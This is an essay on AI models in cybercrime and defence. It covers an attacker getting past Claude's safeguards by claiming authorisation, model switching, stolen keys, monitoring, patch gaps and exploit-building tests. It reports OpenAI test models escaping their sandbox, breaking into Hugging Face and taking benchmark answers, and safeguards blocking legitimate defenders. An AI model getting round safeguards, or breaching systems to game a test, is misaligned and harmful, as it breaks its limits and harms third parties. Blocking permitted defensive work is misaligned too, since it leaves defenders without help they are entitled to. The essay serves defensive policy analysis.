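In June 2026 the security research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an unusually detailed account of a criminal who relied on restrained models. The criminal had taken over a server and was using it to attack other companies. The server's owner copied the intruder's working files before cleaning the machine and gave them to the researchers. The report describes more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code and occasionally OpenAI's Codex, and records of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

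Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a hacker who gave Claude vague instructions and presented the work as authorised. Claude worked out which services a company had exposed to the internet, found weaknesses, wrote exploits and collected the data. GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, so at most one session in a hundred produced a flag. Most of the flags came after he had stolen the data, when he was asking how to make money from it.

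The attacker used restrained models although anyone could download open-weight ones, and he went to some trouble to get them. His copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer. He apparently broke into the developer's server on 2 February and copied the whole installation to his own machine two weeks later. His files included other stolen copies. Once he had the restrained models, though, their safeguards hardly slowed him.

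The hacker's preference for Claude may already be out of date. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security-testing company XBOW, said in August that six months earlier an open-source model given a long, complex task "would just get lost". That was about when the hacker was stealing access to Claude. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that by August the cheaper closed and open-weight models could mostly complete moderately complex attack tasks, and were cheap enough to run repeatedly. OALABS thinks a less restrictive model such as Kimi could probably do everything Claude did for this hacker.

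The attacker's own limitations seem to have held him back more than the safeguards did. The logs contain no proof that he made any money, and he gave away his identity by asking Claude to edit a résumé with his full name on it.

### Which models criminals choose

Other evidence shows criminals using closed models. Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's threat-research group, studied logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models, some apparently through compromised company accounts. Most attackers got past the safeguards simply by claiming to have permission.

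Closed models are probably overrepresented in these logs. Talos studied the traces left by cloud-based AI tools, so an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine and deletes the files would not appear in the sample. Suppose investigators could identify the model in 40% of attacks with closed models but only 4% of attacks with open-weight ones. Even if criminals used both kinds equally, closed models would account for ten of every eleven identified cases.

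Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, also describes attackers using stolen AI access keys. Several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, took keys from the companies they broke into and used them to run further attacks. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks. A French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties and media ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

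A stolen key makes an attacker's activity look like the owner's and lets the attacker run the more expensive model while someone else pays. The low price of open-weight models therefore matters less to these criminals than the cost comparisons suggest.

Other criminals open accounts in bulk. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) describes attackers who automate sign-ups, exploit free trials and replace accounts as they lose them. They also build software that hides who is sending the requests. Google disables the malicious accounts it finds, and Anthropic describes its bans case by case. Neither company can calculate the share of attackers it catches, because it doesn't know how many it misses.

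### Who bears the friction

Refusals should hinder novices most, because a novice can't finish the job alone when a model stops helping. One of Talos's cases partly fits this pattern. Someone with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for knocking websites offline with floods of traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to run it on. The model began to resist as the purpose became clear, but only after it had built the basic tool. From then on, the user had to persuade it again whenever something broke.

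Attackers' lack of skill was usually a bigger obstacle than developers' restraint. Talos found that novices could produce malicious tools that technically worked but had trouble fixing or improving them. One fairly inexperienced user had an AI agent try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Someone with more experience might have looked for another way in much sooner.

Working criminals can get around a refusal by switching models. A Spanish-speaking attacker looking for flaws in small applications inside the messaging service Telegram spent a lot of time trying to persuade a model to continue. He then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his agent then copied an application's database, which held more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. The refusals delayed him once, but they would not delay him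 again as long as the uncensored model was good enough.

Experts gained the most from AI in Talos's sample. Some had built systems that repeatedly found unknown flaws. Ordinary refusals do little to slow them, because their requests look much like those of professional researchers and they have the skill to run a model themselves. Restraint affects them mainly by denying them access to the strongest models.

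Anthropic's cases offer some evidence that restraint slows attackers down. The company found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, and all the hackers it describes used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all failed. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards and may have missed some misuse. Still, the attempt shows that a capable criminal wanted a better model than those he could already use, and that Anthropic kept it from him for a while by not releasing it.

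Restraint can also slow defenders down. OALABS triggered several policy violations while using Claude to build the tool that analysed the hacker's logs. The hacker triggered only ten in more than 1,000 sessions. Someone who describes security work honestly may therefore meet more resistance than a criminal who lies about it. OALABS argues against making the models refuse more.

### Guardrails as a losing battle

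In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the Lawfare essay that called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable, the newsletter writer Tom Uren (2026) uses the OALABS case to argue that routine hacking no longer needs a leading model. He argues that the hacker could have automated just as much of his work with Qwen 3.6 running on his own computer. Stronger safeguards on closed models wouldn't solve the problem, because a criminal and a paid tester can send the same request. Uren therefore wants governments to prepare for everyone having a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their own computer, mainly by improving the security of government and private systems.

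The point about intent is a strong objection to refusals but a weaker one to trusted access, because a professional tester can show a contract or an accreditation. A thief can get around this check by using a tester's account, but has to steal it first.

Uren also gives little weight to what a developer can do after a model has answered. The developer can connect suspicious sessions over days or weeks, close the accounts, warn victims and give evidence to the police. Anthropic likewise banned accounts used by ShinyHunters affiliates, contacted victims and the authorities, and published internet addresses and Telegram groups that the hackers had used, which other companies can now look for. Nobody can do the same for a copy of GLM-5.2 on a private server. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that soon after the model's release in June, hackers on Russian-language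 forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with attacks.

But monitoring often comes too late. By the time Anthropic acted, the affiliates had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records from an airline. In the OALABS case, the owner of the hijacked server discovered the intrusion. The detailed evidence came from logs the agents had saved on that server, and an open-weight model run through similar software could have left much the same logs.

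Bans are also a weak punishment for someone who uses stolen keys. Suppose a hacker loses a key every three weeks and needs a day to find and set up another. The bans then reduce the hacker's working time by less than 5%. They matter more if the investigation behind them sometimes leads to an arrest, since a hacker in prison can't resume work by finding another key.

Monitoring is therefore a reason to prefer that criminals use closed models, even if those models sometimes help them. It also creates a trade-off for developers, because stricter refusals give criminals less help but push them towards models that nobody monitors. The better choice depends on how quickly the developer notices criminals, and outsiders have very little data on that.

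### What police takedowns suggest about displacement

Criminologists call it displacement when attackers respond to an obstacle by moving to a substitute. Police operations against criminal services give some idea of how much it slows attackers. Operation Endgame, an international effort that began in 2024, has disrupted many services that spread malware or steal passwords, but many of them came back. Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware on victims' computers, disappeared in May 2024 and had returned by October. SystemBC was back within three months and DanaBot within six.

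The disruptions still had lasting effects, according to research by the security firm Proofpoint that Uren summarises. As police shut down other password stealers, some criminals moved to one called Rhadamanthys. Police took it down too in November 2025, so its customers had to find a replacement and spend time rebuilding their attacks around it. Sellers also became more suspicious of strangers and restricted who could buy from them. A criminal who eventually finds a substitute may therefore still carry out fewer attacks.

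There is some of the same distrust in the market for AI access. Anthropic found a group that sold discounted Claude access but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, then stole the customers' Claude credentials. Google found that an underground service called Xanthorox, which claimed to run on an independent model, actually depended on commercial ones. Buyers can lose their money or their accounts, or lose access when a developer cuts off a service they thought ran on an independent model.

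Good open-weight models remove many of these obstacles. A ransomware analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots, tricks for getting past safeguards and stolen keys could now build their own tools on GLM-5.2. Changing models is also easier than changing malware suppliers, because many attack frameworks work with several models. Police can disrupt a revived service again, as they did with Bumblebee in May 2025, but they can't take down weights that thousands of people have copied.

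Each account closure can slow down an attacker who moves between closed models, but switching to an open-weight model mostly slows the attacker down once, while they learn to run it or find a host that doesn't ask how they use it. After that, they need to return to closed models only for harder targets.

### What happened after GLM-5.3

If withholding exploit-building models had been preventing a wave of attacks, one should have followed the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, looked for that wave and found little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He expected that this would have led to more cyber incidents, but thought they would have sped up an existing trend without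 creating a new kind of danger.

In an earlier post, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert called attacks on computer infrastructure a far more tangible concern than previous fears about open models. His October claim was about how large the risk was. Some prominent commentators had predicted a disaster if criminals got hold of Mythos, and he thought GLM-5.3 was a test of that prediction.

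After a burst of alarming security news on 21 and 22 October, the month became known as "Black October". Two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, affected PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that both had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, and that PHP's developers scheduled emergency fixes after details leaked. GitLab, which many companies use to store and build their software, fixed a flaw with the maximum score of 10. The flaw affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

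Much of this was defensive work that became public at the same time. Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026), an automated French news summary, reports that OpenAI's models had found the PHP flaws in August and that the finders kept them secret while waiting for a fix. It also reports Joshua Achiam's count, in which only four of about 16 major incidents happened that week and the others were older discoveries. Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) lists a case in which someone posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat, which would not have required a new model.

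Attacks followed some of the announcements. Attackers exploited PHP2Shell against equipment from the security company Palo Alto Networks whose management pages were open to the internet (The Hacker News, *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces*, 2026). Someone also tried to break into the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a version of the Linux operating system. The project had updated GitLab but discovered that a related flaw in the Ruby programming language was still unfixed (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026).

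Black October is therefore poor evidence about GLM-5.3. Restricted and closed models were finding more flaws, and each public fix gave attackers something new to study, whichever model they used. Le Fil IA reports that the number of newly catalogued flaws has risen from about 4,000 to 15,000 a month since April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. That increase also began well before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

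On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry would have to change how it works. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. So far, he wrote, the chaos had mostly affected people who run large digital products, though that could change. He mentioned a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but considered the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator because hackers had robbed it so often.

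His revision makes the prediction harder to test. A collapse of public infrastructure would refute the view that the world is fine, but a gradual rise in break-ins would fit both his position and that of the more moderate people he criticised. A month was also a short trial, because criminals need time to build a new model into their tools and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason to wait and see. Criminal hackers cause harm that society can see and respond to, whereas a hostile superintelligence would try to hide until it could win. This is a fair argument against treating every open-weight release as a catastrophe. But once the weights are public, the response would have to come from better defences or from restraint on later models.

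### What naming the model can prove

Attackers have used open-weight models since August. The Chinese campaigns that ran the hacking tool Artex mostly on DeepSeek are among the best documented, but they relied mainly on known flaws, so they provide little evidence of what GLM-5.3 added.

Google's November report describes both state-backed groups and criminals adopting systems in which several AI agents work together, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026). *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system, with no human involved, exploited flaws that already had fixes. Identifying a system doesn't necessarily show which model it uses, because the same agent software can often run on either a closed or an open-weight model.

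The best evidence of which model an attacker used is a full log from the attacker's machine, as in the OALABS case. For closed models, the developer's records can serve the same purpose. Without either, investigators have to infer the model from the code. In May, Google reported that criminals had planned to use a previously unknown flaw to get past the second login step of a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that they had used an AI model, because their script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini, but the code did not show which model it was.

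Even a complete log can't establish whether an attack would have failed without the model the attacker used. Claude did nearly all the technical work for the OALABS hacker, but another model might well have done it too. The evidence against publishing GLM-5.3's weights would be much stronger if investigators found an unskilled group using a browser exploit that GLM-5.3 had built and that no other model available to the group could have built. Finding no such cases would be weaker evidence for publishing them, because people who run the model privately leave no records with Z.ai.

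Changes in attackers' methods may be more informative than individual cases. Up to August, the criminals in Anthropic's report mostly got in through familiar routes, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. If groups that never had exploit specialists begin to rely on newly built exploits, the difficulty of getting that skill is probably no longer holding them back.

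## What defenders gain from a delay

Slowing attackers down helps most if defenders use the time. Anthropic's case for limiting Mythos Preview depends on several steps happening before an open-weight model reaches the same skill. The restricted model has to find flaws in important software, and people have to check that they are real. The software's maintainers then have to write and release fixes, and users have to install them. If this happens in time, attackers who download the open-weight model will find that many of the flaws it could have exploited are gone.

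Users gain this protection only if every step finishes within the capability lag. If a maintainer has received a report but not acted on it, an attacker with GLM-5.3 can use the flaw just as if nobody had found it.

The sequence can fit within the four to seven months that AISI measured. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainer 90 days before publishing the details, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to fix on average. If people take four weeks to confirm and report a flaw and two weeks to fix it, the fix waits 19 days for the next release, and users install it within another 11 days, the total is 72 days, which is less than four months. The last two figures are for Firefox and for Windows computers that Microsoft updates automatically, and come from *Measuring LLMs’ impact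 on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026).

If the maintainer takes the full 90 days, the total is 148 days. That is about as long as the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, so only flaws found at the very start of that period would have had time to go through every step.

Defenders also had less time than Anthropic expected. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published one that was nearly as good at building exploits.

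### What Project Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began in April with about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

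By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is the clearest example of a partner turning early access into fixes. It found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

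The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the total has since grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July. Anthropic based that number on a survey of some of its partners, who verified the flaws, and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But it does not seem to have published a matching count of fixes.

The public record is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes the results on a dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on 2 November:

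| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of the candidate flaws. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of those are probably false alarms.

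The dashboard listed only 421 fixes around the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. This count matters most for the head start because it covers the fixes that Anthropic's scanning of open-source software had produced by the time attackers could download a comparable exploit-builder.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, and thinks even these figures are too favorable. Anthropic also publishes a ledger that tracks individual flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixed flaws there in November, 15 more than in September. The dashboard shows 208 more fixes over the same two months. It is unclear why the two records differ so much, though Anthropic updates the ledger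 in occasional batches, which may explain part of the difference.

Even at the dashboard's faster pace, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458 flaws in their queue. They will reject some of the reports, but new ones keep arriving. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's average of two weeks per fix was probably shorter than the typical time, because in May it could include only flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

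A longer delay would therefore have helped open-source projects only slowly, because they were short of people and a model that finds flaws faster adds to their backlog.

The long queue would matter less if most of the flaws were minor. Garrity found in September that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and rated another six as low severity. They had not yet assessed the remaining nine.

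VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Attackers may not have wanted the other flaws, but the count would also be low if a head start had let defenders fix them first.

There is better evidence that waiting had a downside. In September the ledger listed two findings as duplicates, and by November it listed more than 1,600. VulnCheck attributes the increase to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If other researchers could find these flaws, some attackers probably could too.

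### Fixes that did not need a restricted model

OpenAI reports many more fixes. Its *Daybreak* (2026), published in June, covers the company's tools for defenders, including Codex Security, which looks for flaws in a customer's code and suggests repairs. The tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically classified more than 500,000 as fixed.

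These figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because OpenAI did not break them down by severity, and an automatic judgement is weaker evidence than a maintainer's release. Most of the customers could also act more easily, since a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer. Anthropic saw the same difference with its similar product, Claude Security. Customers used it with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

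Much of this repair work didn't require a model withheld from the public. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards to most defenders and reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialists. Still, withholding the models best at building exploits could make ordinary repairs more valuable, because it gave companies more time to finish them before attackers had similar tools.

OpenAI has also tried to relieve the shortage of people. Its Patch the Planet project pays security researchers to check findings and prepare fixes before they reach maintainers. More than 30 open-source projects had agreed to take part by June, and an initial five-day sprint led to dozens of accepted fixes. OpenAI also says the security firm Trail of Bits set up a testing lab in less than a day with the models' help. The firm estimates that doing this by hand would have taken at least several weeks.

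Even so, the newest findings came very late in the head start. On 10 August OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system, the core that controls the machine. Each flaw could give an attacker more control than they should have. At the time, OpenAI was still working with others to get the flaws fixed, and less than three weeks later anyone could download GLM-5.3.

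### How a fix can help attackers

Publishing a security fix can endanger users who have not yet received it. When the maintainers of an open-source program repair a flaw, they usually publish the changed code before they ship an update. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and attack people who still have the old version. The time between a fix becoming publicly visible and users receiving it is called the patch gap.

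Attackers can do this with closed-source software too, but they have to wait for the update and compare two finished programs, which is harder.

Building an exploit from a fix used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant examined 25 flaws that attackers had exploited after a fix existed, and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them. Users who updated within a few weeks were therefore often safe.

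In June, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much AI shortens this period. They gave Claude models 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code in web pages. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws. The first took just under an hour and the whole set about 12 hours. The best public model, Claude Opus 4.8, built two with its safeguards off. The researchers tested this part of Firefox on its own, so the exploits did not have to get past the rest of the browser's defences.

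Mythos Preview also turned eight of 21 fixes for the Windows kernel into exploits, without access to the kernel's source code. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, and the average cost was about $2,000. None of the other models tested produced one. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight before Microsoft's automatic update service was scheduled to deliver the fixes to any of the computers. An attacker would still have needed a way into the computer first, because these flaws only increase the power of someone who already has an account on it.

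So in June, Anthropic was withholding a capability that attackers would have found very useful. An open-weight model with the same capability would endanger everyone who was slow to install updates, including people whose software Project Glasswing had just helped to fix.

### Six versions of Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 can do this. Epoch AI had the model attack all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model could use only information that was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

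GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. It built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. A real attacker could use the same access to steal saved passwords. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

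The full cost was much higher, because Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment cut off from the internet. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but few such hackers could have paid for the preparation. A criminal group could spread that cost over many attacks, or someone could share the finished setup. Once the setup exists, $1,000 is a small expense for anyone planning to steal from a web page's visitors.

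The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a separate flaw that had no public fix. Without that flaw, Firefox's other protections would have blocked the model. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The six successes are therefore not independent, and the next version should have been harder to attack. But the model's ability to go beyond the published fixes is still worrying, because shortening the patch gap doesn't protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

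No provider's safeguards interfered, including Z.ai's. Epoch had described the work as a security exercise, as many criminals do.

GLM-5.3 failed to exploit Google Chrome, although Epoch spent around $100,000 more on the attempt. The researchers consider this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, since an attack might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. The failure does show that a published model that can build exploits doesn't succeed against every well-defended program.

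Mozilla had already moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and Google now updates Chrome every week too. Weekly updates shorten the 19-day wait that Xiao and colleagues measured, but they still leave time for an attack. An attacker who starts on the day a version comes out and needs two days to build an exploit has five days to use it before the next version. People who postpone the restart that installs an update are exposed for longer.

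Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them out of testing sooner, and not publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. Each of these steps has a drawback. Fewer people review private fixes, and a hurried update is more likely to break something. Xiao and colleagues suggest a more lasting remedy, rewriting critical parts of programs in languages such as Rust that prevent many memory errors, but that takes far longer than a few months.

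The value of a head start depends on the patch gap. Users who installed a fix before the end of August were safe from anyone who used GLM-5.3 to study it. But maintainers had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws by then, and attackers can use GLM-5.3 to study every later fix. Some of the emergency fixes of Black October also gave attackers something to study. Finding thousands of flaws early could harm people who update slowly, if fixes arrive faster than they can install them.

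### Defenders outside the vetted group

A head start helps people whose software gets fixed, even if they have never heard of Project Glasswing. It does less for defenders who need a capable model themselves. Anthropic had invited roughly 200 organisations by June, and said then that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

ORF Middle East, a research institute, argues that nobody drawing up a list can anticipate who will need help next. It also points out that the restricted programmes barely cover developing countries, so a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to respond to an attack with whatever tools are public. Anthropic's wider application scheme, which now accepts individuals, partly addresses this criticism.

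Safeguards can also block defenders who have approval. The Hacker News reports that, on 50 tasks from a cyber evaluation called CyScenarioBench, Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task for users without approval and 46 for users with Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals. They blocked none for organisations with Red Team Access, for whom the model completed 34. Anthropic may prefer not to help a lone researcher with many of those tasks, but such a researcher may need to build an exploit to convince a doubtful maintainer that a flaw is real.

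OpenAI admitted in August that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Neither company has published figures on how much defensive work it blocks.

### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

The best-documented case of safeguards hindering a defender began with an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can build exploits. It had reduced the models' refusals for the test and had not given them direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages to the test environment. They then identified the model-sharing site Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers, broke into its systems and took the answers from its database.

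Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the security team then wanted AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The team first sent the records to leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

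The team then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They used the model to finish an analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running it themselves also let them avoid sending another company the stolen credentials mentioned in the records.

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the breach. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have had a closed model that would read the records, though it would still have had to send them outside the company. Applying during the attack would have helped little. Anthropic now aims to answer applications for its lowest tier within two days, but even that is a long time when an intruder is inside the network.

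Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider could keep its safeguards and still let known security teams arrange an exception in advance.

The case is a good argument for having capable open-weight models, but a much weaker one for publishing models that build exploits. The investigators needed a model that would read attack code and piece together what it had done. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this, although far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, Hugging Face could have responded in the same way.

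### Who can adapt faster

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can later stop millions more, The Next Web reports. Defenders can copy a good method as easily as attackers can, and there are many more defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models also let defenders inspect neglected software, and Cisco has published a family of such models, Antares, for finding flaws in code. ORF Middle East recommends that most countries build their national cyber defences on open models because they can't count on access to the restricted ones.

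Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which tested GLM-5.2's refusals, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The gang can test a new model on many victims and lose little when it fails. The hospital has to keep its machines running and may have nobody who could set up a 700-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face had its own computing infrastructure and staff who work with AI models every day, so its success shows little about what a small clinic could do.

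Papadatos's objection is weaker when someone else handles an organization's defense. A hospital whose browsers update automatically benefits from Mozilla's work without running a model itself. In June, OpenAI began letting selected security companies use GPT-5.5 in the products they sell, so that their customers could benefit without their own access to the model. Such a product could help a hospital notice an intruder sooner, but it would do much less to protect a medical scanner that accepts software only from its manufacturer and can be switched off for updates only a few times a year.

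## What restraint tells governments, rivals and the public

A hospital has to believe the danger is real before it will pay for faster security updates. In April 2026 Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do and turned away customers who wanted to buy it. The refusal might persuade people more than the description, because companies rarely turn down money, but only if refusing cost Anthropic money.

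### What makes a signal believable

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able ones 1, and the employer can't tell them apart. A year of study costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able one 1. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with a year and a half of study and 1 to everyone else. Only able workers study, because they spend 0.75 to earn an extra 1, while less able workers would have to spend 1.5. The employer can then identify the able workers, even if the course taught them nothing. If the employer asked for only half a year, everybody would study and the employer still couldn't tell them apart.

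A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. A sincere developer and a cynical one lose the same sales by withholding a model, but the sincere one also values preventing the attacks it expects. Suppose a general release would earn $500 million, a reputation for responsibility is worth $300 million to either developer, and the sincere one values the harm avoided at $250 million. The sincere developer withholds the model because doing so is worth $550 million to it, while the cynical one releases because withholding is worth only $300 million.

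When developers can sell restricted access to a model, withholding it from general release no longer shows that they are sincere. If a sincere developer and a cynical one can each recover $300 million by selling to vetted customers, the cynical one's loss from withholding falls from $500 million to $200 million. That loss is small enough that it withholds too, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

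Anthropic recovered some of its money this way, though outsiders can't say how much. It gave partners including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft $100 million in usage credits, according to *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026). The computing time behind those credits usually costs a developer less than the list price, and any AI company would want these customers. The reported price was high, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Amazon's cloud service began offering the model to approved customers on the day of the announcement, according to *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (AWS, 2026).

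The hold on general sales was also short. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The unofficial reference site mythos.one describes it as the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, except that it passes risky requests, such as those about hacking, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic went about nine weeks without selling a model of this class to the public, and has since gone without the sales that its safeguards prevent. That is a real cost, especially as OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 from April, but a cynical company might also have accepted that cost.

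### What followed the withholding of Mythos Preview

When a company withholds a model, people may infer that the model is dangerous or that the company is conscientious. Governments mainly needed to know how dangerous the model was, and they didn't have to take Anthropic's word for it, because AISI ran its own tests.

On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action. They warned leaders that "the timeline is not years, it is months" and told company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The agencies named no AI company. Uren thinks they acted because they no longer believed anyone could keep AI hacking capabilities from malicious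 users, which would mean they were preparing for restraint to fail.

The timing also makes it hard to give the withholding credit. Fable 5 had been on general sale for almost two weeks by then, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the same month. Later warnings had even more causes. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) connected the letter to recent breaches by AI models, including the accidental attack on Hugging Face. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

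Isolating the effect of withholding the model requires knowing how governments would have responded if Anthropic had published the same results but sold the model to everyone. They would probably have issued much the same warnings, perhaps sooner, because attackers would have had the model too.

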